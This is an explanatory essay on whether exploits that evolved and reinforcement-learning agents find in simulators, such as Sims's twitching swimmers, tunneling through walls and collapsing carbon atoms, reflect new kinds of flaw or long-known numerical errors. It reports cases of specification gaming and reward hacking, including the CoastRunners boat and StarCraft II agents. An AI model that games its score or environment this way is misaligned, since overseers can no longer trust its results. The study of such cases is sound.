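# Are the simulator exploits that AI agents find new kinds of flaw or known numerical failures?

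## How agents come to exploit simulators, and why the kind of flaw matters

A simulator is a program that computes how a modelled world changes, usually in small time steps. Since at least the 1990s, researchers have bred and trained artificial agents, such as walking robots, swimming creatures and video game players, inside simulators. An automatic search tries many versions of an agent's behaviour and keeps those that score well. Quite often it keeps an exploit, which is a behaviour that scores well because of a flaw or omission in the simulated world, without doing the task as intended. Karl Sims, for example, bred simulated swimmers, some of which gained speed by twitching small body parts so fast that errors in the simulator's arithmetic pushed them through the water. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes this case and many others.

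Sims had not planned for the twitching, but people who write simulators know that crude arithmetic can create energy from nothing when objects move fast. Did the twitching exploit a new kind of flaw or a known one?

Whether these flaws are new or known kinds matters outside simulation because some writers treat such exploits as small-scale evidence about computer attackers far more capable than any human. Defenders can prepare for a kind of flaw that engineers already understand, even without knowing where it will appear next, but they can't prepare in the same way for a kind that no one has thought of.

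### One step of a simulated world

The simulator holds a state, a list of numbers that gives the position and velocity of every body. It repeatedly computes the next state from the current one, and the interval between the two is called the time step. The documentation of Box2D, a physics engine for two-dimensional games, recommends a fixed time step and describes 1/60 of a second as usually good enough for high quality. At that time step, a car travelling at 30 metres per second moves half a metre between states, and the simulator computes nothing in between.

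MuJoCo is a physics engine common in robotics and machine learning. According to MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter of its documentation, one round goes roughly like this:

1. The engine checks the stored positions and velocities for invalid or unacceptably large numbers, and resets the state if it finds any.
2. It works out where every part of every body lies and makes a list of the contacts between them.
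3. It adds up the forces that do not come from contact: gravity, springs, the drag of a fluid, and the pushes of the agent's own motors or muscles.
4. It solves for the contact forces, which keep solid bodies apart and produce friction.
5. It checks the resulting accelerations for absurd values.
6. The integrator, a rule for computing the next positions and velocities from the present ones and the forces, moves the state forward by one time step.

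The middle of this list is Newton's second law for many linked bodies. In MuJoCo's notation, with *a* for the accelerations, it is *M a + c = τ + Jᵀf*, where *M* is the inertia of the bodies, *c* combines gravity and the effects of rotation, *τ* is the applied forces (including the agent's), *f* is the forces from contacts and other constraints, and *Jᵀ* converts *f* into joint coordinates. Everything except *f* is fairly routine to compute. Once the engine has *f*, it solves for *a* and passes it to the integrator.

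Box2D uses a simple integrator, semi-implicit Euler. For a time step *h*, it sets the new velocity to *v + h·a* and the new position to the old position plus *h* times the new velocity. This treats the acceleration as constant for the whole step, which causes little error when forces change slowly but makes the computed motion drift away from the true motion when they change a lot within one step.

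A separate piece of code reads the simulation's state and returns a score, such as the distance a creature has covered. The agent's controller reads its sensors and sets the motor forces for the next round.

Every one of these stages is an approximation, in large part for speed. The Box2D documentation lists performance as one reason for its approximate methods, along with the fact that some differential equations have no known solution and some constraints have no unique one. Users may see objects bounce a little when the settings forbid any bounce, or slow-moving shapes overlap for a few time steps. When MuJoCo checks for collisions, it replaces most irregular shapes with their convex hull, so a cup behaves as though it were filled to the brim unless the user builds it from several convex pieces.

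Contact with friction is harder still. The standard model of perfectly hard contact leads to an NP-hard problem, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. MuJoCo's developers write that many popular engines therefore rely on "poorly-documented shortcuts" whose equations of motion are difficult to characterise. They regard the hard-contact model and their own softer one as different approximations to physical reality.

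A user can make a simulation more accurate by using more computing time, for example by taking smaller steps. But someone running an optimizer (any search process that keeps what scores well) always has a reason to prefer speed. MuJoCo's developers say that no simulation is fast enough for optimization, because every gain in speed allows more samples and so better results. The pressure to accept rough physics is therefore strongest when a search will try millions of odd movements in the simulator.

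### How a search arrives at a glitch

Most of the recorded cases come from two families of optimizer, evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning. An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of more or less random designs, simulates each one, and scores its performance with a fitness function, a formula that the researcher has chosen. It makes more copies of the designs with high scores, mutates the copies at random, and simulates the new generation. Reinforcement learning trains one agent or a few. The agent acts repeatedly in the simulated world and receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to increase the total reward over time.

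Suppose two simulated swimmers both cover ten metres, one by paddling and the other by exploiting an arithmetic error. The fitness function gives both the same score, and the algorithm selects on that score alone. If the second swimmer covers eleven metres, it wins. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes optimization as agnostic to human intent, meaning that it does not distinguish a brilliant insight from a clever loophole. A person asked to swim makes many assumptions about what swimming is. Designers tend to leave those assumptions out of the code because no human player would need them stated, but the agent is bound only by the code.

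Neither kind of search requires knowledge of the flaw or access to the simulator's source code. If a swimmer happens to twitch slightly and gains a few centimetres from the error, it leaves more descendants. Some of them twitch faster, and after enough generations most of the population moves that way. The flaw only has to give a small advantage at the start. For the same reason, a flaw that lowers the agent's score will rarely show up in its final behaviour, however serious it is.

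What the search finds also depends on how common a behaviour is among the possible designs. Lehman and colleagues report an experiment by Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici, who evolved controllers for small two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. The textbook solution steers with small corrections to left and right. Many of the evolved robots instead spun their way to the light, because a very large share of the possible controllers produce spinning and only a tiny share produce the textbook steering. Spinning was a legitimate solution, and in some respects a sturdier one. But the same effect favours glitches. If thousands of sloppy movements trigger an error and only a few careful ones produce a good stroke, the search will probably find the error first.

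### The two collections of cases

For a long time such stories circulated by word of mouth, since a bug that ruins an experiment seldom makes it into the published paper. To record them, Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists on digital evolution. They received 90 submissions and chose 32, which represent the work of more than 50 researchers. Those who submitted the chosen stories became co-authors, so most of the accounts are first-hand. The collection appeared as a preprint in 2018, and *Artificial Life* published the final version in 2020.

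*AI Finds A Way* appeared in August 2026 as a sequel that covers machine learning as a whole. Dharna and colleagues asked for anecdotes on social media and through their own networks, and wrote to researchers who they thought had relevant stories. They present 26 anecdotes from the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are newly documented, and the other ten come from papers, interviews and blog posts. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune helped organise both projects, so the sequel is hardly an independent check on the original. Both projects also selected for surprise, so they are useful for identifying mechanisms but are poor evidence of how often anything happens.

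Much of this material does not involve faulty simulators. The 2018 collection includes evolved furniture and dance music, and the 2026 one includes Move 37, played by the Go program AlphaGo.

### A flawed world or a badly chosen score

An agent that cheats, in the loose sense, may be exploiting a flaw in the score or a flaw in the physics, and Sims's creatures illustrate both. When he evolved creatures to move over land, he scored them by their average ground speed during ten simulated seconds. The search produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over. The fault was in the score, which rewarded falling. The simulated gravity was fine, since a real pole would topple in the same way. Sims fixed the problem by letting each creature settle before the scoring began. For the twitching swimmers, speed through the water was a fair measure of what he wanted, but the simulated physics was wrong.

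Dharna and colleagues make the same distinction by what the researcher has to fix. The researcher has to change the reward if the agent did something valid that nobody wanted, and the environment if the agent got past the challenge through a glitch or a missing rule. Their best-known example of a bad reward is a boat in the racing game CoastRunners that kept circling a lagoon, hitting the same three targets, and scored about 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race.

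Dharna and colleagues admit that the boundary between flaws in the environment and flaws in the reward is fuzzy. In one experiment with the strategy game StarCraft II, agents learned to run out of the area in which they had control, and the game's built-in program then took over and fought the battle for them. Dharna and colleagues count this as a flaw in the environment because the researchers fixed it by changing the rules at the boundary of that area. If the researchers had subtracted points instead, it would have counted as a flaw in the reward. A case in Lehman and colleagues' collection is also hard to classify. William Punch and some physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search placed all the atoms on a single point. The physicists' energy model served as both the simulated world and the score. Lehman and colleagues list the case under misspecified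 fitness functions, although the physics was what failed.

The question of whether agents find new kinds of flaw concerns only flaws in the simulator itself, because a badly chosen score is a mistake about what to ask the agent to do. Someone attacking a computer system already has their own goal and needs a defect in the system. The closest equivalent in a simulator is code that computes something its developers would call wrong, or the absence of a rule they took for granted.

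### Unknown unknowns, or old bugs and a new tester

Fairly simple searches already find flaws that a simulator's designers had not imagined. According to the unknown-unknowns argument, a far more capable attacker would surprise human defenders in roughly the same way, using kinds of attack that they could not list in advance.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues come close to this in *Specification gaming* (2020), a post for DeepMind. They grant that simulator bugs look irrelevant to the real world, which has no simulator, but they see the deeper problem as a failure of abstraction, in which the designer assumed something false about how the world works. For example, the designer of a traffic management system might assume that the routing software has no security holes, and a sufficiently clever agent could find one. Such assumptions are often "details that simply never occurred to the designer".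 This is a weaker claim than the unknown-unknowns argument needs, because a security hole that never occurred to a traffic planner may be of a type that any security engineer would recognise.

That gap leaves room for another reading, in which the agents are a new kind of tester but the bugs they find are old. Lehman and colleagues classify the simulator cases as "unintended debugging" and point out that exploits reveal hidden faults, which researchers can then fix. After Sims repaired his simulator, his creatures evolved many ways to move that respected its physics. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers for Physically Simulated Creatures*, a 2001 article about attempts to repeat Sims's work on ordinary PCs, included among its stated aims highlighting deficiencies of off-the-shelf physics engines. The current Box2D manual warns that discrete time steps can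 cause tunneling, in which a moving object passes through another because the two don't overlap at any moment the simulator checks, and it describes two countermeasures. The manual is too recent to prove what engineers knew in the 1990s, but it shows that engine builders treat a whole group of failures as one familiar problem.

Researchers' surprise at an exploit does not show that the flaw is new. Lehman and colleagues define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, and they stress that it is subjective. A biologist or a games researcher can be astonished by something that a specialist in numerical methods would have predicted. Lehman and colleagues also warn of hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how predictable an event was once someone has explained it. This bias can make a new flaw seem like a known one, because nearly any glitch sounds familiar once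 explained. Showing that an exploit belongs to a known kind therefore takes evidence that does not depend on hindsight, ideally a textbook, manual or bug report that described the failure before the agent found it.

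## What would make an exploit new: instance, class and channel

A flaw can be new in one program and still be of a known kind. We need exact definitions of a few terms to distinguish a new flaw from a new kind of flaw.

An instance is one flaw in one system, such as the arithmetic error in Sims's simulator. A failure class is a group of flaws that share a cause and can be addressed by a common remedy. A class-wide remedy removes or limits the whole class, including instances that nobody has found yet. For example, Box2D's countermeasures against tunneling also work in games that its developers have never seen.

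A channel is a route by which an agent's actions affect the outcome. For a simulated walker, the intended channel runs from its motor forces, through its contact with the ground, to the distance it covers. A novel channel is one that is missing from the designers' description of the system. If the walker's movements directly changed the number in memory that records its score, that would be a novel channel, even if the cause were an ordinary programming mistake. So an agent can exploit a known class of flaw through a novel channel, and it could also exploit an unknown class of flaw through a channel the designers had described.

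### New to whom

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguishes two meanings of "new". An idea is P-creative (psychologically creative) if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative (historically creative) if, so far as we know, nobody else has had it before. Boden's example is a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Her idea is P-creative but not H-creative, because Shakespeare had it first. Every H-creative idea is also P-creative, but most P-creative ideas have already occurred to someone else.

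We need a level in between for simulator exploits. Suppose numerical methods courses cover a failure that nobody who breeds virtual creatures knows about. An exploit of it would be new to the designer and the field, but not to everyone.

Each level of novelty needs its own evidence. The designer's word is usually enough to show that a flaw was new to the designer, and Lehman and colleagues collected many such accounts. Novelty to the field is harder to establish, because so many of these bugs go unpublished that the lack of a published report means little. One earlier document can refute a claim that a flaw was new to everyone, but no literature search can prove it, which is why Boden adds "so far as we know".

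The unknown-unknowns argument works only if an exploit is new to almost everyone, because defenders can read other people's manuals. If an exploit was new only to the designer, the designer had not come across the relevant knowledge, which is a real but much more ordinary weakness.

### Three questions to ask of every case

1. Had anyone described the failure class in print before the agent found this instance of it?
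2. Would a remedy then available for the class have stopped the exploit?
3. Did the route lie within the system as its designers described it?

The answers for instance, class and channel can differ for a single exploit. Engineers may know a failure class for decades without having a practical fix, as with perfectly hard contact, where the exact problem takes too much computation to solve in general. In such cases, a published warning would have helped the designer little. The question about the channel tests whether the designers understood their own system, which they can misunderstand even when every bug in it is familiar.

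An exploit supports the unknown-unknowns argument most strongly if no one had described its class, no existing remedy would have stopped it, and it ran through a novel channel. Designers rarely write down a full description of their system, so judging whether a channel is novel usually means inferring that description from the code, the published paper and the list of things the agent was supposed to control.

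### How wide a class should be

Whether an exploit counts as new depends on how broadly its class is defined. No simulator exploit is new if the class is "software bug", and every exploit is new if the class is a mistake in one particular line of one program. Neither definition is informative, because each gives the same answer for every exploit.

Defining a class of flaws by their common remedy makes its breadth less arbitrary. "Software bug" is too broad, because no specific measure prevents them all. A single faulty line of code is too narrow, because fixing it protects only the program that contains it. Defining classes by remedy also suits the purpose of the question, because defenders prepare for flaws nobody has seen yet by using remedies that cover a whole class.

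People who build such systems sometimes make a similar distinction. *A Tutorial Review of Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2026) describes a method for finding stable arrangements of atoms that uses a fast statistical estimate of the energy in place of a slow quantum calculation. A trust radius keeps the search from relying on the estimate far from points where the slow calculation has already run, and a separate limit keeps atoms from coming too close together. The tutorial treats the two limits separately "because the failure mode is different". An arrangement can be close to known points by the method's own measure and still contain two atoms that nearly overlap.

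The same passage points to the best objection to this choice, which is that it is circular. The definition above classifies failures by their remedies, but the tutorial classifies remedies by the failures they prevent. Some remedies are also broader than others. "Keep atoms a certain distance apart" is a narrow case of "never trust an energy model where nobody has tested it." MuJoCo uses an even broader measure, resetting the simulation when it finds extremely large numbers, whatever caused them. A class defined by that check alone would group errors that have nothing else in common.

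Requiring a shared cause as well as a shared remedy resolves the problem with the MuJoCo check, which catches a symptom, but only partly answers the charge of circularity. It helps more to use remedies that practitioners documented before the case arose, and to keep the scope they gave them, so that nobody can tailor the class to the verdict. Even then, two documented remedies of different scope may lead to different verdicts on the same exploit. Such a case has no single answer, and anyone classifying it should report both verdicts.

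### Surprise and hindsight

Boden's account of surprise helps explain why a known kind of flaw can astonish a designer. She describes three sorts of surprise. An event may be improbable, like an outsider winning a horse race. An idea may fit a way of thinking you already had, although you had not realised it belonged there. She compares this to leaving the motorway and finding a pretty village that was on the map all along. Finally, something may seem impossible until it happens. An exploit of a known class can surprise a designer in the second way, and it may even seem impossible if the designer did not know about that class of flaw.

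Hindsight bias, by contrast, tends to make new flaws look old. Lehman and colleagues warn that readers who understand an anecdote may discount the experimenters' surprise. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 article, reports Fischhoff's original experiments on the bias. Participants read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some read only the account, while others also read that one of the outcomes had happened, which was false for most of these groups. In all 24 comparisons, people given an outcome rated it as likelier than the uninformed group did, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

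They also could not ignore the information. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the average gap was still 9.2 points. In a third, he asked them to guess the answers of other students who had not known it, and the gap was 8.7 points. Anyone judging what Sims should have foreseen in the 1990s faces much the same task as the people in the third experiment.

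The bias threatens the claim that an exploit belongs to a known class, because knowing the outcome also changes which facts seem relevant. The account of the war mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". People who believed that the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.28 for people who knew no outcome and 4.11 for people who believed that the Gurkhas had won. Similarly, someone who has just learned that a swimmer exploited an integration error may now read a remark about step size in an old textbook as a clear warning.

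Later evidence on the strength of the bias is mixed. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17, which varied with people's familiarity with the task. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of the 1975 experiments, with 890 participants, and two later failures. The evidence on surprising outcomes, which matter most here, is also mixed. According to *The Role of Surprise in Hindsight Bias*, surprise can weaken or even reverse the bias. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, conclude that surprising outcomes can strengthen it, but only when people find a coherent explanation that resolves the surprise. Readers usually learn of a simulator exploit together with such an explanation.

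The warning about hindsight bias by Lehman and colleagues probably does little good on its own. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct past perspectives might. In *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) found that people also tend to think they knew the results of scientific experiments all along, but less so after considering how the research could have turned out differently. FORRT lists a successful replication of that work with 608 participants.

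A document older than the exploit helps to reconstruct how things looked before the exploit was found, but it doesn't fully protect against hindsight. The person classifying the cases still chooses the passage after learning about the exploit, and a long manual contains a warning that fits almost anything. The question about remedies is less exposed to this problem. In principle, someone can install the old remedy in the old simulator, run the search again and see whether the exploit disappears. The result doesn't depend on how familiar the exploit sounds.

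### The carbon atoms on a single point

William Punch's search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms is a good case for testing these questions. The physicists working with him hoped to find a new structure resembling a buckyball, the hollow cage of 60 carbon atoms. They supplied what Lehman and colleagues call a well-vetted model of the forces between atoms, and Punch's team supplied the evolutionary search. When the search put every atom at the same point, the irritated physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics. The programmers replied by asking why the physics model didn't handle that "edge condition".

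Real atoms repel each other strongly at short range. An energy model has to imitate this with a formula, and some formulas do so only down to a certain distance. One of them is the Buckingham potential, which gives the energy of two atoms that are not bonded to each other. At a distance *r* the energy is

*U(r) = A·e^(−Br) − C/r⁶*

where *A*, *B* and *C* are positive constants that depend on the kinds of atom. The first term is the repulsion and the second the attraction. As *r* shrinks towards zero, the repulsion levels off at *A*, while the attraction grows 64-fold every time the distance halves. Below a certain distance the computed energy therefore falls without limit, and a search for low energy that gets that far will keep going. A lecture slide on this formula, the University at Buffalo's *Van der Waals Repulsion*, tells students to beware of its "anomalous" attraction at short range.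 The related Lennard-Jones formula avoids the trouble, because its repulsion typically grows as 1/*r*¹² and so outruns the attraction.

Lehman and colleagues do not say which formula the physicists used, and a model of bonded carbon would probably have had a different one. But the same flaw can occur with other formulas, because physicists fit an energy model to arrangements that actually occur, and elsewhere its values are whatever the formula happens to give. *Symmetry-restricted energy landscapes as a benchmark for machine learned interatomic potentials* (2026) describes the same weakness in models that learn from data. Their training examples rarely include atoms that almost touch, so their errors there can be large. Evolutionary search does not itself cause the collapse. Deaven and Ho (1995), in *Molecular geometry optimization with a genetic algorithm*, used it with a different energy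 model for carbon, started from random positions, and found real cage structures up to the 60-atom buckyball.

Someone had probably described this class in print before Punch's search, but the dated evidence is thin. The defect of the Buckingham potential follows from the formula itself, and *A new variation of the Buckingham exponential-6 potential* (2015) offers a version whose short-range repulsion has no singularities, meaning points where the energy becomes infinite. *An Improved Real-Space Genetic Algorithm for Crystal Structure and Polymorph Prediction* (2008) describes a constraint added because the search might otherwise have kept removing atoms and shrinking the crystal's repeating cell until the calculation stopped. That collapse is related but not the same. Neither Lehman and colleagues nor the Buffalo slide gives a date for Punch's search, so none of these documents proves that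 the warning came first.

It is clearer that a remedy was available decades ago. The simplest one, a minimum distance between atoms, only requires the program to compare two numbers, which any programmer could have arranged then. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a recent example, gives each generated structure 10 points for physical plausibility, then deducts 8 if any two atoms are closer than 0.5 ångström (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and 3 if the smallest distance is between 0.5 and 1. *A Tutorial Review of Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, also recent, describes a method that moves atoms gradually and limits each step to *½(1 − q)·d*, where *d* is the smallest distance between any two atoms and *q* is a number between 0 and 1. If the two nearest atoms each move that far straight towards each other, a gap of *q·d* remains. The physicists' own patch did prevent the atoms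 from piling up.

The exploit used no novel channel, because the search chose the atoms' positions and the model returned an energy, as intended. The physicists had not included a rule against positions that no physicist would propose. Such a position is an unchecked state, a situation that the program accepts although its developers assumed it could not occur.

When Punch's team ran the search on the improved model, the search again found very low energies, this time by violating another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Lehman and colleagues do not name the law. If the class is defined by the narrow remedy, a rule against overlapping atoms, the second flaw belongs to a different class, because the rule did not stop it. If the class is defined by the wider remedy, a trust radius, both flaws may belong together as results of using the model where nobody had tested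 it. However, the physicists wanted a structure that nobody had seen, and a search that stays near tested arrangements is less likely to find one, unless the researchers can check each unfamiliar candidate with a slower and more accurate calculation.

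## Errors from stepping through time: free energy and missed collisions

The search for carbon structures failed because a formula gave the wrong energy for stationary atoms. When bodies move, a simulator can go wrong even if all its force formulas are right, because it computes the forces only at separate moments. The integrator may add energy that no force supplied, and the collision code may detect a collision late or miss it. Karl Sims's twitching swimmers exploited errors in the integrator. Some of his jumping creatures, and a later population of soft robots, exploited errors in contact handling.

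### How a simulated spring gains energy

The simplest example is a mass *m* on a spring of stiffness *k*. When the mass is displaced by *x* from its rest position, the spring gives it an acceleration of *−ω²x*, where *ω = √(k/m)* is the angular frequency, or 2π times the number of swings per second. Without friction, the energy *E = ½mv² + ½kx²*, where *v* is the velocity of the mass, should stay constant.

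Explicit Euler, the simplest integrator, takes the velocity and the force at the start of a step and holds both fixed until the end:

*x₁ = x₀ + h·v₀*

*v₁ = v₀ − h·ω²·x₀*

To find the new energy, put these values into the formula for *E*. Squaring *x₁* produces a cross term of *+k·h·x₀·v₀*, and squaring *v₁* produces one of *−m·ω²·h·x₀·v₀*. Because *k = mω²*, the two cancel, and the remaining terms add up to

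*E₁ = E₀ · (1 + (ωh)²)*

Roussel (2019) derives the same factor as 1 + *h²k/m* in the lecture slides *Symplectic integration methods*. The factor is greater than 1 whatever the mass's position and velocity, so the energy rises at every step.

If *ω* is 10 per second, or about one and a half swings a second, and the time step *h* is 0.01 seconds, then *ωh* is 0.1 and each step multiplies the energy by 1.01. After one second, or 100 steps, the spring has about 2.7 times its starting energy. After ten seconds it has about 21,000 times that starting energy.

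The energy gain is visible in a plot of *v* against *ωx*, where the true motion follows a circle whose radius depends on the energy. Each explicit Euler step follows the tangent and ends on a slightly larger circle. *An Introduction to Physically-Based Modeling*, computer graphics course notes by Witkin, Baraff and Kass, uses this picture to warn that a smaller step slows the outward drift but never eliminates it. Over a time *t* the energy grows roughly as *e^(ω²ht)*, so halving the step to 0.005 seconds halves the exponent and reduces the gain after one second from 2.7 times to about 1.65 times.

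Frequency matters more than step size because the rate of energy growth depends on the square of the frequency. A spring with *ω* = 50, simulated with the original step of 0.01 seconds, gains 25 percent more energy with each step and ends the first second with about five billion times its starting energy. An optimizer that rewards speed can therefore get far more free energy from fast, small movements than from slow, large ones.

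### Integrators that limit the error

Semi-implicit Euler, the integrator in Box2D, moves the mass with the new velocity instead of the old one: *x₁ = x₀ + h·v₁*. It doesn't conserve the energy exactly, but on a spring it does exactly conserve a quantity close to it:

*½mv² + ½kx² − ½hk·x·v*

Roussel proves the equivalent result for the mirror-image method, which updates the position first, and there the last term has a plus sign. Since the last term is small when *h* is small, the true energy can only oscillate around a fixed value. For the spring with *ω* = 10, it stays within about 5 percent of that value however long the simulation runs. The method takes no more computation than explicit Euler, but if *ωh* is above 2, the spring's energy grows without limit under this method too.

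Implicit Euler uses the velocity and force at the end of the step. On the spring, it divides the energy by 1 + (*ωh*)² at each step, so the same example loses about 63 percent of its energy in the first second. An agent can't extract free energy from a spring that behaves like this, but the method also removes energy from legitimate movement. The engine also has to solve a system of equations at every step, because the unknown new values appear on both sides. Roussel's slides end with another implicit scheme, which conserves energy exactly but also requires solving equations.

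All of this was known by the time people began to evolve simulated creatures. *Examples and Numerical Experiments*, a textbook chapter by Hairer, Lubich and Wanner, dates explicit Euler to 1768 and credits de Vogelaere with discovering, in 1956, the property that keeps semi-implicit Euler well behaved. The chapter compares the two methods by simulating a planet in an elliptical orbit. Even with 400,000 very short steps, explicit Euler wrongly sends the planet spiralling outwards. Semi-implicit Euler, with steps 100 times as long, keeps the planet on a closed path, although it distorts the ellipse and slowly rotates it. The explicit method's energy error grows steadily with time, while the semi-implicit method's stays bounded.

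*Understanding Cromer's Stable Solutions Using the Euler Approximation paper* (Slaton, 2025) explains a 1981 article that brought the point to a wider audience. In it, the physicist Alan Cromer proved that the semi-implicit method, which he called the last-point approximation, is stable. He remarked that the methods differ more in how well they preserve quantities such as energy than in how well they approximate the motion at each moment. By 1993, choosing Cromer's method was ordinary advice among people who used these methods. In *Re: Favourite diffeq algorithms?*, posted to an MIT mailing list for mathematical software, alexp (1993) recommended it because under explicit Euler "the energy increases monotonically".

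A related literature deals with stiff systems, in which some parts change much faster than others. According to *Numerical Methods for Stiff Ordinary Differential Equations*, a chapter of lecture notes, Curtiss and Hirschfelder observed in 1952 that explicit methods failed on equations for certain chemical reactions, and in 1963 Dahlquist traced the failure to the methods' poor stability. Computer graphics had the same trouble with cloth and other stiff materials. In *Implicit Methods*, slides for a course at the SIGGRAPH conference, Baraff and Witkin (1997) warned that a simulation blows up if the time step is too big, and that sometimes the step has to be so small that "you never get anyplace".

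### The twitching swimmers

The first version of Sims's simulator used a simple Euler method. According to Lehman and colleagues, it worked well for typical motion but built up errors when parts moved faster.

Lehman and colleagues do not record which forces were responsible. Springs are one candidate, because Sims's joints pushed back with spring forces when a limb bent past its limit. The simulated water is another, and it would explain why the twitching parts were small. Sims gave every moving surface a drag force proportional to its area and its speed. With *c* for the strength of the drag, explicit Euler turns this into

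*v₁ = v₀ · (1 − hc/m)*

Drag should only slow a part down. But if *hc/m* is greater than 1, the computed drag reverses the part's motion, and if it is greater than 2, the part ends the step moving faster than it started. At *hc/m* = 2.5, a part moving forwards at 1 metre per second ends up moving backwards at 1.5, with more than twice the energy. Halving every dimension of a part quarters its surface but divides its mass by eight, so *c/m* doubles. Sims also made the maximum strength of a muscle proportional to the cross-section of the parts it joined, so small parts could accelerate harder. An explicit method should therefore fail first on small, light, fast-moving parts.

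Sims's paper of July 1994 describes a better simulator. It uses a Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg method, which computes the forces several times within each step, estimates the error from one extra evaluation, and shortens the step when the error is too large. Erwin Fehlberg had developed such methods at NASA in the late 1960s. Sims typically needed between one and five steps for each frame of 1/30 of a second. The creatures that move most violently need the most precision, so they take more steps to simulate. This integrator was probably at least part of how Sims fixed the exploits, though Lehman and colleagues say only that he patched them.

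In the same paper, Sims warned that any bugs that let energy leak in, "or even round-off errors", "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". He called this a lazy and often amusing way to debug a physics program, though not necessarily the most practical. The web page for his video of the creatures, *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994), links to a reel of "bloopers" in which they found unexpected ways to cheat.

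The warning shows that Sims recognised the twitching as part of a general class of failure, but he may well have learned this from the swimmers themselves. The older literature is better evidence that the flaw was already known. De Vogelaere's work came 38 years before Sims's paper and Cromer's article 13 years before it, and both concern this particular weakness of explicit Euler.

Remedies were also available. The least demanding, semi-implicit Euler, would have stopped the energy gain from springs, but the overshoot would have remained if the simulator still computed drag from the old velocity. An adaptive step limits both errors. The swimmers got their free energy through muscles, joints and water, which Sims had built to move creatures, so they were exploiting an inaccuracy in the intended means of movement.

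### Collisions that fall between two checks

Most collision code checks only whether two bodies overlap at the current time step. If a body is on one side of a wall at one check and on the other side at the next, it doesn't overlap the wall at either check, so the code finds no collision.

Suppose a ball of diameter *d* flies straight at a wall of thickness *w*. The ball touches the wall as long as its centre is within a stretch of length *w + d*. In one step the centre moves a distance of speed times *h*, and the simulator can miss the collision if

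*speed × h > w + d*

A ball 0.1 metres across overlaps a wall 0.2 metres thick along a 0.3-metre stretch of its path. At 30 metres per second and 60 steps a second, the ball moves 0.5 metres per step, so it can jump over the whole stretch. If its starting distance is random, it passes through the wall about 40 percent of the time. Below 18 metres per second, it never passes through because each step is shorter than the stretch.

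A person playing a game would occasionally see a ball go through a wall. An optimizer can make this happen on every attempt, because a simulator usually repeats the same steps when it starts from the same state. A mutation that moves the launch point by a few centimetres may be enough, and every descendant then inherits the exploit.

Smaller time steps can prevent missed collisions. In the example, 100 steps per second would be just enough, but would take two thirds more computing. The required number of steps also rises in proportion to the fastest speed anything in the simulation can reach, and an optimizer that selects for speed keeps raising that speed. Thicker walls work too, if the designer is free to choose them.

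Continuous collision detection deals with the cause by considering the whole path between two states and computing when the bodies would first touch. For a ball and a flat wall, this takes one division. If the gap is 0.15 metres and the ball moves at 30 metres per second, they meet after 0.005 seconds, well within a step of 1/60 of a second. The engine can then stop the ball at the wall. Bodies that rotate have curved paths, so the engine has to search iteratively for the first moment of contact. Roboticists had worked on this problem well before Sims evolved his creatures. John Canny published a method for moving polyhedra in 1986.

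Continuous collision detection takes extra computation for every pair of bodies that might meet, so engines limit its use. By default, Box2D applies it to moving bodies against static ones, but not between two moving bodies, to keep the simulation reasonably fast. A user who wants the full check has to mark a body as a "bullet". An experiment can therefore run without the full check even when its engine supports it.

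When Sims's 1994 simulator found that two parts had penetrated too deeply, it went back and took a shorter step. This limits how far parts sink into each other, but it doesn't prevent tunneling, because a body that passes right through another within one step leaves no penetration for the simulator to detect.

Hiller and Lipson (2012) describe another partial measure in *Dynamic Simulation of Soft Heterogeneous Objects*. Their simulator, VoxCAD, builds soft bodies from small cubes called voxels. Comparing every pair of voxels at each step would take too long, so the program keeps a list of pairs within two voxel widths of each other (the collision horizon). At each step it adds up how far the fastest voxel could have moved, and it renews the list before any unlisted pair could have met. In one test this raised the speed from about 140 to 834 steps per second. A listed pair can still, in principle,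 pass through each other within a single very fast step, and Hiller and Lipson say the simulator isn't intended for extremely fast collisions.

### Collisions that the simulator detects late

In most simulators, objects can't tunnel through the ground because it has no far side. A foot that has sunk into the floor is still below the surface at the next check, so the simulator always detects the error eventually. The outcome then depends on how the simulator corrects the error.

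A common correction is the penalty method, which pushes overlapping bodies apart as though a stiff spring lay between them. At a penetration depth of *d*, the force is *k·d*, where *k* is the spring's stiffness. In continuous time, the body stores ½*kd*² of energy in the spring as it slows down and gets the same amount back on the way out.

In a stepped simulation the body may be just above the floor at one state and already at depth *d* at the next. It travelled that distance without resistance and still has its full speed *v*. But the simulator now computes the force of a compressed spring, and the stored energy of *½kd²* has come from nowhere. The depth can be as much as *v·h*, the distance travelled in one step. If the simulator computed the rest of the contact exactly, the body would leave with an energy of up to

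*½mv² + ½k(vh)² = ½mv² · (1 + kh²/m)*

This has the same form as the factor for explicit Euler, because *k/m* is *ω²* for the contact spring. At 60 steps a second, a 1-kilogram body hitting a floor with a stiffness of 3,600 newtons per metre can bounce back with twice the energy it arrived with. If the moment of impact falls at random within the step, the average gain is a third of the maximum, or 33 percent here. A real simulator also makes errors as the body leaves the floor. If it holds each force constant for a full step, it keeps pushing the body briefly after contact ends.

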